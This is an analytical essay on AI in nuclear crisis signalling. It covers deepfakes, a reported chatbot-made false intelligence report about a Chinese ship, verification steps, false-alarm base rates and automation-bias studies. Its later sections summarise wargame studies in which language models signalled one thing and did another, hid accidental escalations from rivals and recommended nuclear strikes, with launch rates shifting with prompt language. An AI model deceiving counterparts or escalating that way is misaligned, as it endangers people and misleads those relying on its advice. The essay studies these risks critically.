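A receiver who has learned to distrust images can also reject a real one. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit this gives dishonest people, who can dismiss genuine evidence as a deepfake.

*The Liar's Dividend*, by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals and then saw an invented response by the politician. Politicians who falsely called the story misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or said nothing. The tactic worked against written reports but largely failed against video.

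The experiments measured support for a politician in a scandal, whereas a leader facing a nuclear threat has to decide whether to believe it, and a mistake can do great harm. The video result may also be out of date, since the researchers ran the experiments before anyone with a phone could make convincing AI footage. The text result is more relevant, because a leader usually learns of a rival's signal from a written report.

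Trump's reaction to the carrier footage shows how one fake can discredit other evidence. In a post recorded by the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, he dismissed pictures of burning ships and buildings as AI-made. He also called a *Wall Street Journal* report of damage to five American refuelling aircraft false, while conceding that one of the five was out of service. He was right that the footage of the Abraham Lincoln was fake, but the Associated Press later found that Iran had hit American bases, including aircraft and buildings. The post may have been meant only for the public, and it doesn't show what Trump believed in private. PolitiFact (2026) warned readers during the same war about false accusations that real images were AI-made.

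A signal dismissed as fake has the same effect for the sender as one that never arrived. A leader who doesn't want to back down has a motive to call the evidence fake, and advisers may find it easier to agree than to argue. The sender may then conclude that its rival saw the warning and chose to ignore it.

A sender can reduce this risk by making its signal easy to check. It can publish a statement on its official site and send a signed copy through diplomats, which the rival can verify with a key it already holds. If it is moving bombers, it can fly them where the rival's own radar will pick them up, and avoid sending decoys in the same week. The sender has to give up some secrecy to do this, and if it usually relies on deception, its rival may doubt the signed copy as well.

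## Checking machine-written warnings and intelligence reports before acting

Authentication doesn't catch mistakes that a government's software makes when interpreting genuine material, so someone has to check the reasoning in an intelligence report as well as its sources.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, told the story for CNN on 18 September. Their article, which nuclear-news (2026) reprinted, gives this sequence:

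1. An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The intelligence came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the material on board.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, a format that officers trust, and sent it out.
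4. US forces prepared to intercept the ship.
5. Just before the operation, officials looked into the report and discovered how the analyst had produced it.

All of this comes from anonymous sources, and some parts have more support than others.

| Claim | Support in CNN's article |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of those four |
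| Military aircraft were in the air | One of those two, and one other source |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| Similar AI errors have occurred elsewhere in US intelligence | One source |
| What the cargo really was | CNN could not find out |
| Whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product | Unclear |

The four sources may all have heard the story in the same meeting, so they are not necessarily four separate pieces of evidence. The Pentagon neither confirmed nor denied the story. In *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, a defence official told The Daily Beast that the department doesn't comment on specific intelligence reports but remains committed to "rigorous verification" of intelligence. If the Pentagon gives that answer about true and false stories alike, it isn't evidence either way. Infobae's *EEUU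 defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia tras artículo de plan militar* (2026) carried the same statement and noted that Beijing had not commented by 18 September.

Three Democratic senators with senior posts on committees that oversee intelligence or defence, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, later asked for investigations by inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs. Their letter, as quoted in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, doesn't confirm the story. Although the senators might have known more than the press, the letter relies on public reports and mentions only a "potential AI-hallucination".

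Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. That seems too strong, because both governments would have had to make many more decisions between a boarding and a nuclear war. But a boarding would still have sent Beijing a signal. Chinese officials could have found out what their own ship was carrying. If the cargo was harmless, they would have had to decide whether Washington had made an honest mistake or invented an excuse to seize the ship. An American statement blaming a chatbot would not have been credible on its own, because Washington could easily have made it in either case.

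### When a chatbot guesses

When a chatbot can't answer a question correctly, it can either say that it doesn't know or give a wrong answer. Its guessing rate is the share of such questions on which it gives a wrong answer.

The guessing rate leaves out the questions a model gets right, so it is not an overall error rate. Suppose a model can correctly answer 80 questions out of 100 and has a guessing rate of 60 per cent. It will give wrong answers to 12 of the other 20, so 13 per cent of its answers will be wrong. With a guessing rate of 4 per cent, only 1 per cent of its answers will be wrong. On an obscure subject where the model can correctly answer only 30 questions, 58 per cent of its answers will be wrong at the higher rate and about 9 per cent at the lower. An analyst who has found a chatbot reliable on ordinary questions may therefore trust it too much on a rare one, such as what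 an unusual industrial material is for.

A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial products, so using a government chatbot would probably not avoid this problem.

### Five steps before acting

The ship case suggests a procedure for checking any report that could lead to the use of force. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Step | How it could have exposed the error | Time for a ship | Time for a missile warning |
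|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the raw source | An officer could have compared the manifest with the report's description of the cargo | Under an hour for someone with the right clearance | Seconds, if the operator's screen already shows the sensor data |
| Mark every machine-made inference | The sentence identifying the cargo would have carried a label saying that a chatbot wrote it | Minutes for the analyst | None, because designers do it in advance |
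| Find a second source that used neither the same model nor the same data | Photographs of the loading, or a human source at the port, might have contradicted the report | Hours to several days | Minutes, while a different type of sensor looks for the missiles |
| State the confidence | The report would have shown how much depended on the chatbot's answer | Minutes | Seconds, if engineers have already measured the error rates |
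| Name who can stop the action | Anyone with doubts would have known whom to call before aircraft took off | None until someone uses it | None until someone uses it |

The raw source can be wrong or out of date. The senators' letter also cites reports that an AI targeting system relied on old geographical data in a US strike on Minab in Iran. According to Agahi, a strike there on 28 February hit an elementary school and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. If the reports about the data are right, the software could have processed every entry correctly and still helped to select a school. The first step therefore has to include checking the date of the raw source as well as its content.

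For the second step, the wording matters as much as the label. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, 2024) gives the example of an algorithm that looks for signs of a missile being fuelled. A report of "fueling" may lead an analyst to look for more information, whereas "preparing to launch" adds a conclusion about the rival's plans. Similarly, a report could say that a manifest lists a metal with both civilian and military uses, and put the claim about nuclear weapons in a separate, labelled sentence. Labels will lose their value if nearly every sentence has one, so they should distinguish a chatbot's translation or summary from its conclusions.

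A second chatbot reading the same manifest would be poor confirmation, just as two copied reports count as one. American missile warning already follows a stricter rule, dual phenomenology, which requires two independent sensing methods, such as satellites and ground radars, to confirm a possible attack. Depp and Scharre ask whether the United States should also require confirmation from two separate AI systems trained on different data. A warning system would need both rules, because two models reading the same faulty sensor could both be wrong. For the ship, a nuclear materials specialist who read the manifest without the chatbot could have usefully checked the identification, but not whether the manifest was accurate.

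To state a confidence level, the writer must break the conclusion into parts. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the intelligence about the manifest is accurate, a 60 per cent chance that the chatbot has identified the material correctly, and a 50 per cent chance that such material is for a weapons programme rather than a factory. The chance that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 27 per cent. An officer who saw that figure would probably want more evidence before boarding. The 60 per cent figure should come from tests of the tool on similar questions, because the chatbot's own stated confidence could be another guess.

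In the ship case someone stopped the operation, but CNN's account doesn't identify the person or explain what prompted the closer look. Naming an officer with the authority to halt an operation makes stopping a mistaken one less dependent on luck. That officer also needs time and access to the underlying intelligence. Human operators were involved when American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, but Depp and Scharre write that the operators didn't fully understand the automated systems they were supposed to control.

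The military had time to make these checks in the case of the ship, though commanders may object that they waste the time AI saves. A cargo ship travelling at 15 knots covers 360 nautical miles in a day, and a military that can fly aircraft over it can also follow it while a specialist reads the manifest. Waiting would have done serious harm only if the ship was about to reach port.

AI saves enough staff that some can be assigned to check its output. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how an American Army corps used the Maven targeting system with 20 people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Adding another 20 people to check the results would still leave a staff about one fiftieth of the old size.

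The US military has no common procedure of this kind. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, with no single rule for verifying what the tools produce. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to give its three million personnel access to leading AI models. Congressional auditors found that a month later the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

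No procedure can keep every AI-generated error out of distributed intelligence, although the senators want standards that would. It is more realistic to apply the strictest checks to the few reports that could start a fight with a nuclear-armed state.

### The false alarm of 1983

Officers had to judge machine-made warnings long before language models existed. When the Soviet satellite system reported American missiles in September 1983, Stanislav Petrov had to decide within minutes whether to believe it. The number of missiles reported was suspiciously small, and Depp and Scharre mention that early-warning radars had not detected anything. Petrov reported a malfunction.

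Checking ground radar was a version of the third step, since radar works differently from a satellite that detects the heat of a launch. But ground radar can't detect a missile until it has risen above the horizon, so it would also show nothing in the first minutes of a real attack. The radar was therefore least useful in those minutes, when Petrov most needed it, and he had to rely heavily on his own judgement.

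Depp and Scharre use the case to argue that AI often lacks the understanding of context that Petrov had. That is less obvious with current language models, which can easily explain why a first strike with five missiles would be strange. But because they can also easily explain why an enemy might launch five missiles at the leadership before a larger attack, an officer would still have to decide which explanation to believe.

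Petrov also had an advantage over the officers who planned to board the Chinese ship, because he knew that his warning came from a machine and that the machine was new. Their standard report apparently didn't show how the analyst had written it. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House official for arms control, argues in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that nuclear states have since arranged their systems so that no single person is in Petrov's position. That reduces the danger from one person's mistake, but it helps less when everyone in the chain has received the same false report.

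### Why most alarms are false

Attacks are far rarer than deepfakes, so even an excellent warning system will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a system decides once a day whether an attack has begun, detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If an attack happens on average once in 100 years, or 36,500 days, the system will produce about one true alarm and 36 or 37 false ones over that period. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 36.5), or 2.6 per cent.

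The table shows the results under different assumptions. Each sensor still detects 99 per cent of attacks, and where there are two sensors, both must raise the alarm.

| Situation | Chance of attack on a given day | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 36,500 | 1 day in 1,000 | 2.6% |
| One better sensor | 1 in 36,500 | 1 day in 10,000 | 21% |
| Two independent sensors | 1 in 36,500 | 1 day in 1,000,000 | 96% |
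| Two sensors that share one in ten of their false alarms | 1 in 36,500 | About 1 day in 10,000 | 21% |
| One sensor in a severe crisis | 1 in 100 | 1 day in 1,000 | 91% |
| One sensor in a severe crisis that also causes more false alarms | 1 in 100 | 1 day in 100 | 50% |

Adding a second sensor helps more than any other improvement, but most of the benefit disappears if the two sensors share even a tenth of their errors. That is why the second sensor needs a different model and different data.

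The crisis rows matter most for signalling. The same alarm from the same machine deserves almost no belief in peacetime but a great deal when war already seems likely. Each side can therefore make the other's false alarms less dangerous by persuading it that no attack is coming. The last row assumes that a crisis multiplies false alarms by ten, which is possible because both sides are moving aircraft, jamming radars and sending decoys. A system's peacetime record may then be a poor guide to its accuracy in a crisis.

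The same method shows why Petrov's doubt about the five missiles was reasonable. Suppose he had started from the 91 per cent chance of a real attack in the severe crisis row. If only 1 per cent of real attacks would begin with so few missiles, but half of false alarms would show so few, then seeing only five has a likelihood ratio of 0.02 and reduces the chance of a real attack to 17 per cent. That is still far too high to ignore, but a leader who expects some forces to survive has a strong reason to wait for better evidence.

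### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

All five steps rely on people who are willing to doubt a machine. Kahn and colleagues tested this willingness in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or under, had attended university, and had done the same exercise in 2022.

Each participant had 10 or 7 seconds to judge from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, participants then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and they made some of the advice wrong. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the advice by looking carefully at the picture.

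| Result | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The third row is the most useful for judging a warning system because it covers only the rounds in which the AI gave wrong advice, while the second row divides the mistakes by all the rounds. The third row also adjusts for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. On that measure, cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow a bad recommendation, but they still followed about one in twelve.

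Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as algorithm aversion, meaning that people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. The figures probably don't show this. The public completed 7,020 rounds, of which 45 per cent had AI advice and half were easier, so about 1,580 were easier rounds with AI advice. The researchers' total is 1,592, so they seem to have counted every such round, including those where the AI agreed with a correct first answer and participants had no reason to switch. They acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of AI from confidence in one's own answer.

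The difference between cadets and the public is more convincing, but its cause is uncertain. West Point selects its cadets and teaches them about AI. The cadets also took part three years later, when more people had used AI tools. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to want help, although the adjusted estimate takes practice scores into account.

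Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the researchers called the adviser thoroughly tested and in 4.6 per cent when they called it still in testing. The public reacted about equally to both descriptions. Whether the adviser was human or AI made almost no difference to the cadets. The difference between the two groups supports telling officers how well a tool has performed in tests, provided they are also trained to use the information.

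CNN's sources, by contrast, said that young analysts tend to trust AI tools uncritically. Both accounts could be right. A cadet in the experiment knew that the advice might be wrong and could check it against a picture in seconds, while an analyst may have a long manifest, a deadline and a superior who wants more reports. The officers who received the report about the ship may not have shown automation bias, because they apparently didn't know that AI had produced it.

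The experiment also tested only one kind of automation bias, in which people accept a wrong recommendation. It could not measure how often people fail to act because a machine has given no warning. In a warning centre, that error could mean missing a real attack.

Training people simply to distrust machines would create other dangers. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the information under extreme stress. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. People who use a more reliable warning system may therefore need more deliberate practice at spotting its rare mistakes, for example through exercises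 in which instructors plant a false report.

### AI that removes false alarms

AI could also make alarms more reliable by reducing the number of false ones. In the base-rate table, a tenfold reduction raises the probability that an alarm is real from 2.6 to 21 per cent. Agahi describes several ways AI might help. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to decide whether it was probably a missile. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or look for odd patterns in a sensor's readings that suggest a fault. Detecting faults could be especially valuable because technical failures have caused several past nuclear false alarms.

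Machine learning is better suited to these tasks than to identifying an unknown cargo. Missile tests and space launches provide real examples, and engineers can measure how often the software is wrong. The inputs are measurements of a physical object, and the question is narrow. A program that classifies an object as too slow to be a missile also leaves the judgement about the rival's plans to someone else.

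Former officials expect considerable benefits from AI. Vaddi says in ChinaTalk's discussion that faster detection could give a president more time and better information, and that even a few minutes matter. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department, goes further, saying AI "has to be throughout our NC3 complex" except in the decision to use nuclear weapons. These are informed expectations, and no measured results from a working system are public yet.

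Some proposals are closer to how AI was used in the ship case. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss, according to Agahi. The analyst's chatbot also combined several kinds of intelligence, but the connection it produced didn't exist. Such a tool is useful for suggesting where to look, but its suggestions should go through all five steps before anyone acts on them.

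A filter can also discard a real warning. Suppose software removes 90 per cent of false alarms but also 2 per cent of true ones. In the peacetime example, an alarm becomes about eight times more likely to be real, while the chance of missing an attack rises from 1 to 3 per cent. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the consequences of missing an attack. A country whose submarines would survive a first strike can accept it more easily than one whose missiles would all be destroyed on the ground. The system can reduce the risk by moving doubtful tracks to a second screen instead of deleting them, so that an operator can still find them if another sensor raises an alarm.

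## Judging a rival's intentions with AI advice

After analysts confirm that a rival has moved its missiles, officials still have to judge why. The rival may be preparing to attack, or it may be trying to deter an attack. Officials can now ask a language model about the rival's intentions and get a fluent answer in seconds.

### How a model reaches a judgement

A language model asked about a rival's missile movement relies on people or other software to describe the movement in words, translate the rival's statements and write the question. The model then builds its answer one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each from those its training makes likely to come next. Its training text probably includes histories of crises, military doctrine, journalism and thrillers. If the question resembles many passages in which a missile movement came before an attack, the model is more likely to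 write about an attack.

If the analyst asks for a probability, the model normally generates the number in the same way as the words around it. There are far too few past cases to calculate a rate, although a figure such as 74 per cent looks like one.

Engineers can test missile-detection software on real launches, but they have little data for testing an AI's judgement of intent. Zatsepina (2026) points out in *Waltzing into uncertainty* that governments may still be hiding other nuclear near misses, so a model can learn from a badly incomplete record without its users realising. Outcomes don't reveal intentions either. If a state moves its missiles and then doesn't attack, its opponent may have deterred it, it may never have planned to attack, or its leader may not have decided. Famous crises make poor tests because the model's training data probably includes how they ended.

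### One act, two readings

A judgement of intent depends heavily on how often a rival with no plan to attack would do the same thing, and governments have different ideas about that. English speakers usually translate the Russian word *sderzhivanie* as "deterrence", but it is closer to "restraining" or "holding back". The usual Western idea of deterrence is to threaten a response. Russian strategists, as Zatsepina explains, also include active steps to hold an opponent back before it acts, ranging from diplomatic signals to the possible use of nuclear weapons. Russia's 2024 policy on nuclear deterrence also aims to keep the adversary uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation.

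Suppose Russia moves short-range nuclear weapons out of storage during a conventional crisis with NATO. Before the move, an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Russia plans to use them, and an 80 per cent chance that it would move them if it had such a plan. The table uses invented numbers to show how the analyst's conclusion depends on how likely they think Russia would be to move the weapons without such a plan.

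| What a Russia with no plan to use the weapons would do | Chance that it moves them anyway | Likelihood ratio | Belief that it plans to use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threaten a response and wait | 10% | 8 | 47% |
| Act early to hold NATO back | 60% | 1.3 | 13% |
| Act early, after NATO has raised its own alert | 80% | 1 | 10% |

The two rows in this example agree on what happened and on what a Russia planning nuclear use would do. They differ only because of an assumption that a chatbot's answer may never mention. A model trained largely on Western writing could easily adopt the first row, because Western analysts already tend to assume that Russian planners think as they do, a habit known as mirror-imaging. The second row isn't always safer to believe, though, since the early steps that Russian thinking allows can include a nuclear strike.

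Zatsepina expects AI to make such misunderstandings worse, but bases this on doctrine and leaders' statements and makes no claim about the systems Russia uses. The effect also depends on how officials use the model. An analyst could give it the Russian documents and ask it to interpret them on their own terms, which might correct a Western habit faster than retraining a department would.

Russian military science uses the term reflexive control for shaping the information an opponent receives so that the opponent chooses what Russia wants. This requires a good understanding of how the opponent reaches decisions. If Western analysts relied on a commercial model, Moscow could buy access to the same model and test how it interpreted a draft statement.

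### Three models play national leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put language models in charge of rival nuclear states and recorded their announcements, actions and private explanations. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against a copy of itself. One of the two invented states had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a larger army.

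On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and cities. The models received only descriptions of the actions, not their scores, which ranged from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

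According to the detailed description of how a turn worked, a model saw its rival's signal only on the next turn, after both had acted. The signal therefore came too late to warn the rival about the move it accompanied, and could only build or damage the sender's reputation.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched the signal | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Action went further than the signal | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
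| Action fell short of the signal | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Payne reports that the models' actions matched their signals about 70 per cent of the time overall, though the three models' rates average 66 per cent. Claude's rate varied with the stakes. Its actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time when they scored below 200, a range that covers everything up to deploying nuclear weapons forward. Between 200 and 500, 27 per cent matched and 70 per cent went further than the signal. Above 500, 40 per cent matched and 60 per cent went further.

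The scoring probably exaggerates this change. An action counted as matching a signal if their scores were within 50 points of each other, so a model that announced limited sanctions (20) and then exchanged artillery fire across the border (60) would have matched its signal. Higher on the scale, neighbouring steps are often 100 points or more apart, so a difference of just one step often counts as a mismatch. But some of Claude's gaps were far too large for the scoring to explain. On the last turn of one 40-turn game, it signalled a forward deployment of nuclear weapons (175) but threatened its rival's cities (850).

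None of the models chose any of the eight concessions, even the smallest, a symbolic gesture of restraint. The mildest action they took was to return their forces to where they had been before the crisis, which they did in 45 choices (6.9 per cent). Payne finds this somewhat alarming. The rules explain at least part of this behaviour, because the side that escalated further gained territory, and a side that gained enough won outright. Several scenarios also included warnings to the leaders that backing down would cost them allies or invite new challenges.

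Threats usually did not make a rival retreat. The models issued 285 conditional threats, and the rival de-escalated on the next turn after 27 per cent of them. Repeated warnings in one game may even have encouraged an attack. The briefing for that game said that whoever struck first would probably survive. GPT-5.2 signalled a final nuclear warning three turns in a row while gradually increasing its nuclear attacks. Gemini took the warnings as cover for a larger strike and launched an all-out nuclear attack on the fourth turn.

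### Accidents and misleading reputations

The simulation also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5, 10 or 15 per cent chance of raising it by one to three steps. The chance was higher when the model had rated the risk of miscalculation higher. The program told the model that the escalation was accidental, but showed its rival only the resulting action.

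Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. The models were prompted to consider revealing them, but none told its rival that an escalation was unintended. Rivals attributed the escalation to the other leader's character or plans. An admission might not have helped much, since a deliberate attacker could also call its attack an accident.

The paper is inconsistent about how GPT-5.2 twice reached all-out nuclear war. The main text attributes both cases to accidents, but several footnotes describe GPT-5.2 as choosing all-out war. The appendix supports the main text, so only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning (950) in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign (725) in the other, and accidents raised both to all-out war (1,000). These jumps of one and three steps on the ladder both fit the accident rule.

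The second of those games is the best example of a misleading reputation. GPT-5.2 had shown restraint against Gemini for 18 turns, and on turn 18 it signalled a nuclear threat but ordered only a conventional assault. Gemini noted the pattern of unfulfilled threats and forecast that GPT-5.2 would again stay below the nuclear threshold. On turn 19 GPT-5.2 signalled an expanded nuclear campaign and chose one, which the accident then made worse. Payne describes this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation, but its signal on turn 19 was true. The published record of that turn lists the action as 1,000, so the match rates may also count some accidents as deception.

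Claude made a similar mistake in a 12-turn game. It was well ahead on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. Claude forecast a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won.

In both games, GPT-5.2 abandoned its restraint as a deadline approached. The games with deadlines also had different stories from those without, such as a plot to overthrow the government, so the simulation can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story. Even so, a rival's record of restraint shows how it behaved under earlier conditions, and an adviser who relies on it should ask whether those conditions still hold.

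The forecasts also show why a good average record can be misleading. Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the rival's actual move 66 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 51 per cent for Gemini. But the models underestimated the rival's move by 200 points or more in 6 to 11 per cent of cases, and some of those errors decided the game.

These results are limited evidence about AI advisers. The models played leaders who were trying to win, and no human read their forecasts, so the games didn't test whether the forecasts would improve or worsen a person's decisions. Twenty-one games are also too few to estimate rates precisely, and the developers have since replaced all three models.

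In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay objects that abstract games offer little insight into real escalation. Keay ran hundreds of simulations of more concrete cases, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. Simulated states usually used nuclear weapons when they were about to lose the conventional war, well before their survival was at stake, and the nuclear use usually stayed limited. Keay's earlier tabletop exercises with people had led to similar conclusions, but the two results may not be independent because Keay had given the AI model material that included lessons from wargames.

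AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* makes a different objection, that elected leaders are too confident in their own judgement to let an AI decide on a launch. That seems right, but a leader who would never hand over the decision may still read an AI's assessment of the rival's intentions.

### Asking again, and asking differently

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) studied AI models as advisers to a named country. Two international relations scholars wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises that might escalate, and eight models recommended what the country should do. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose among no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. The researchers varied the country and some of the wording, shuffled the options and gave each model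 every prompt five times, collecting about 380,000 responses.

The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of escalation responses, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and each model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of responses. In Payne's simulation, by contrast, at least one side reached or passed the level of limited nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. Much of the difference is probably because a model answering a single question is not in a long contest and has no territory to gain.

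The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five answers were the same for only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. For 24 per cent of the prompts, a model gave a nuclear recommendation in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear option in 30 per cent of its answers to a question, and two analysts each ask it once, there is a 42 per cent chance that only one of them will get a nuclear recommendation, and neither could tell from their own answer that the other's was different.

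A model's advice could be consistent without being cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same answer five times on 72 per cent of escalation prompts, more than any other model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

Changing the country's name affected the models' recommendations more than adding wording that stressed danger and mentioned a nuclear strike. Averaged across the models, 31 per cent of recommendations were nuclear when North Korea was deciding and 10 per cent when the United States was. The added wording raised the share by at most 8 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for only three models. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling the difference between countries a bias. Some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early, and in a sample of the models' explanations, a quarter of the responses about China mentioned its policy of not using them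 first. But an analyst who asks a model what North Korea would do next may get a forecast that reflects this gap between countries, without learning whether the difference comes from evidence or from North Korea's reputation.

The benchmark has no correct answers or human answers to compare with. It also leaves out choices that a real adviser might prefer, such as sending a private message or asking for more information.

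The choice of language, such as English or Japanese, can matter even more. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models as advisers to a nuclear-armed state in a board game. The opponent had no nuclear weapons, and a launch guaranteed victory. The prompts never mentioned civilians or ethics. When the state was certain to win without a launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93 per cent of English runs and 17 per cent of Japanese ones. Language made little difference when a launch was the only way to win, with rates of 97 per cent in English and 90 per cent in Japanese.

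To find out why, the researchers told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. The table gives launch rates when victory was already certain, with 30 runs per cell.

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in English | 93% | 37% |
| Prompt in Japanese | 80% | 7% |

The language Claude reasoned in mattered much more than the language of the question. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing associates nuclear weapons more strongly with their victims, and Claude did bring up moral costs more often when it reasoned in Japanese. But merely adding the instruction to reason in English, which looks like a technical setting, raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent, almost as large an effect as the change of language.

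Using Japanese isn't a general safeguard either. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched less often in Japanese than in English, but it launched every time in French. We can also learn little about deterrence from the game, because the opponent couldn't retaliate.

Users can deliberately reduce escalation by language models. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) adapted an earlier wargame in which copies of one model play eight countries for 14 days. They used a small model, Mistral-7B, expecting it to escalate readily because it had little safety training. They ran each version ten times and scored the countries' actions from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

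| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Prompt to weigh goals against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Prompt to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. Suppose the model gives "warning" a 50 per cent probability of being the next word, "bluff" 30 per cent and "attack" 20 per cent. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them, which gives 66, 24 and 11 per cent. At temperatures close to zero, the model almost always writes "warning". Its answers become more consistent, but the analyst has learned nothing more about the rival and can no longer see that the model gave "attack" a 20 per cent probability.

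Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature. Their results show that careless use makes escalation worse than it needs to be, at least with this model. But a model told to think about de-escalation will propose more of it, even when the rival is about to attack. The study scored how aggressive the advice was but did not measure whether it was right. An official who wanted support for a tougher policy could presumably write a prompt that made the advice more aggressive.

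### When simulations shape the crisis

A model can also run a crisis forward and show a leader what might happen next. James Johnson calls the result "synthetic foresight" in *GenAI and synthetic foresight at the brink* (2026), and describes three ways in which it could make a nuclear crisis more dangerous:

- Extreme paths come to seem normal. If a model keeps simulating a Chinese nuclear response to American naval activity near Taiwan, planners may begin to treat an unlikely event as a standard one and write it into their plans.
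- The system misattributes intent. When Iran retaliated against an American base in Qatar in 2025, it arranged the strike to avoid casualties, and human analysts recognised the restraint. Software that labelled the strike simply as aggression would have lost the signal.
- Simulations fulfil themselves. One side raises its alert because its model predicts an attack, the other side's model interprets the alert as preparation for an attack, and its response seems to confirm the first prediction.

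The first mechanism seems plausible because writers on war write much more about escalation than about crises that officials quietly defused, and models learn from that writing. The second is most convincing for systems that reduce an event to a label. A current language model could probably explain Iran's restraint if someone gave it the context, though it might also produce a good argument for the opposite view.

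The third mechanism is the most dangerous because each new piece of evidence looks genuine. In the last row of the table about Russia, NATO's own alert has made a defensive response so likely that the movement of weapons is no evidence of an attack. An analyst who forgets the alert and uses the first row will raise the estimated probability of an attack from 10 to 47 per cent, and may recommend another alert.

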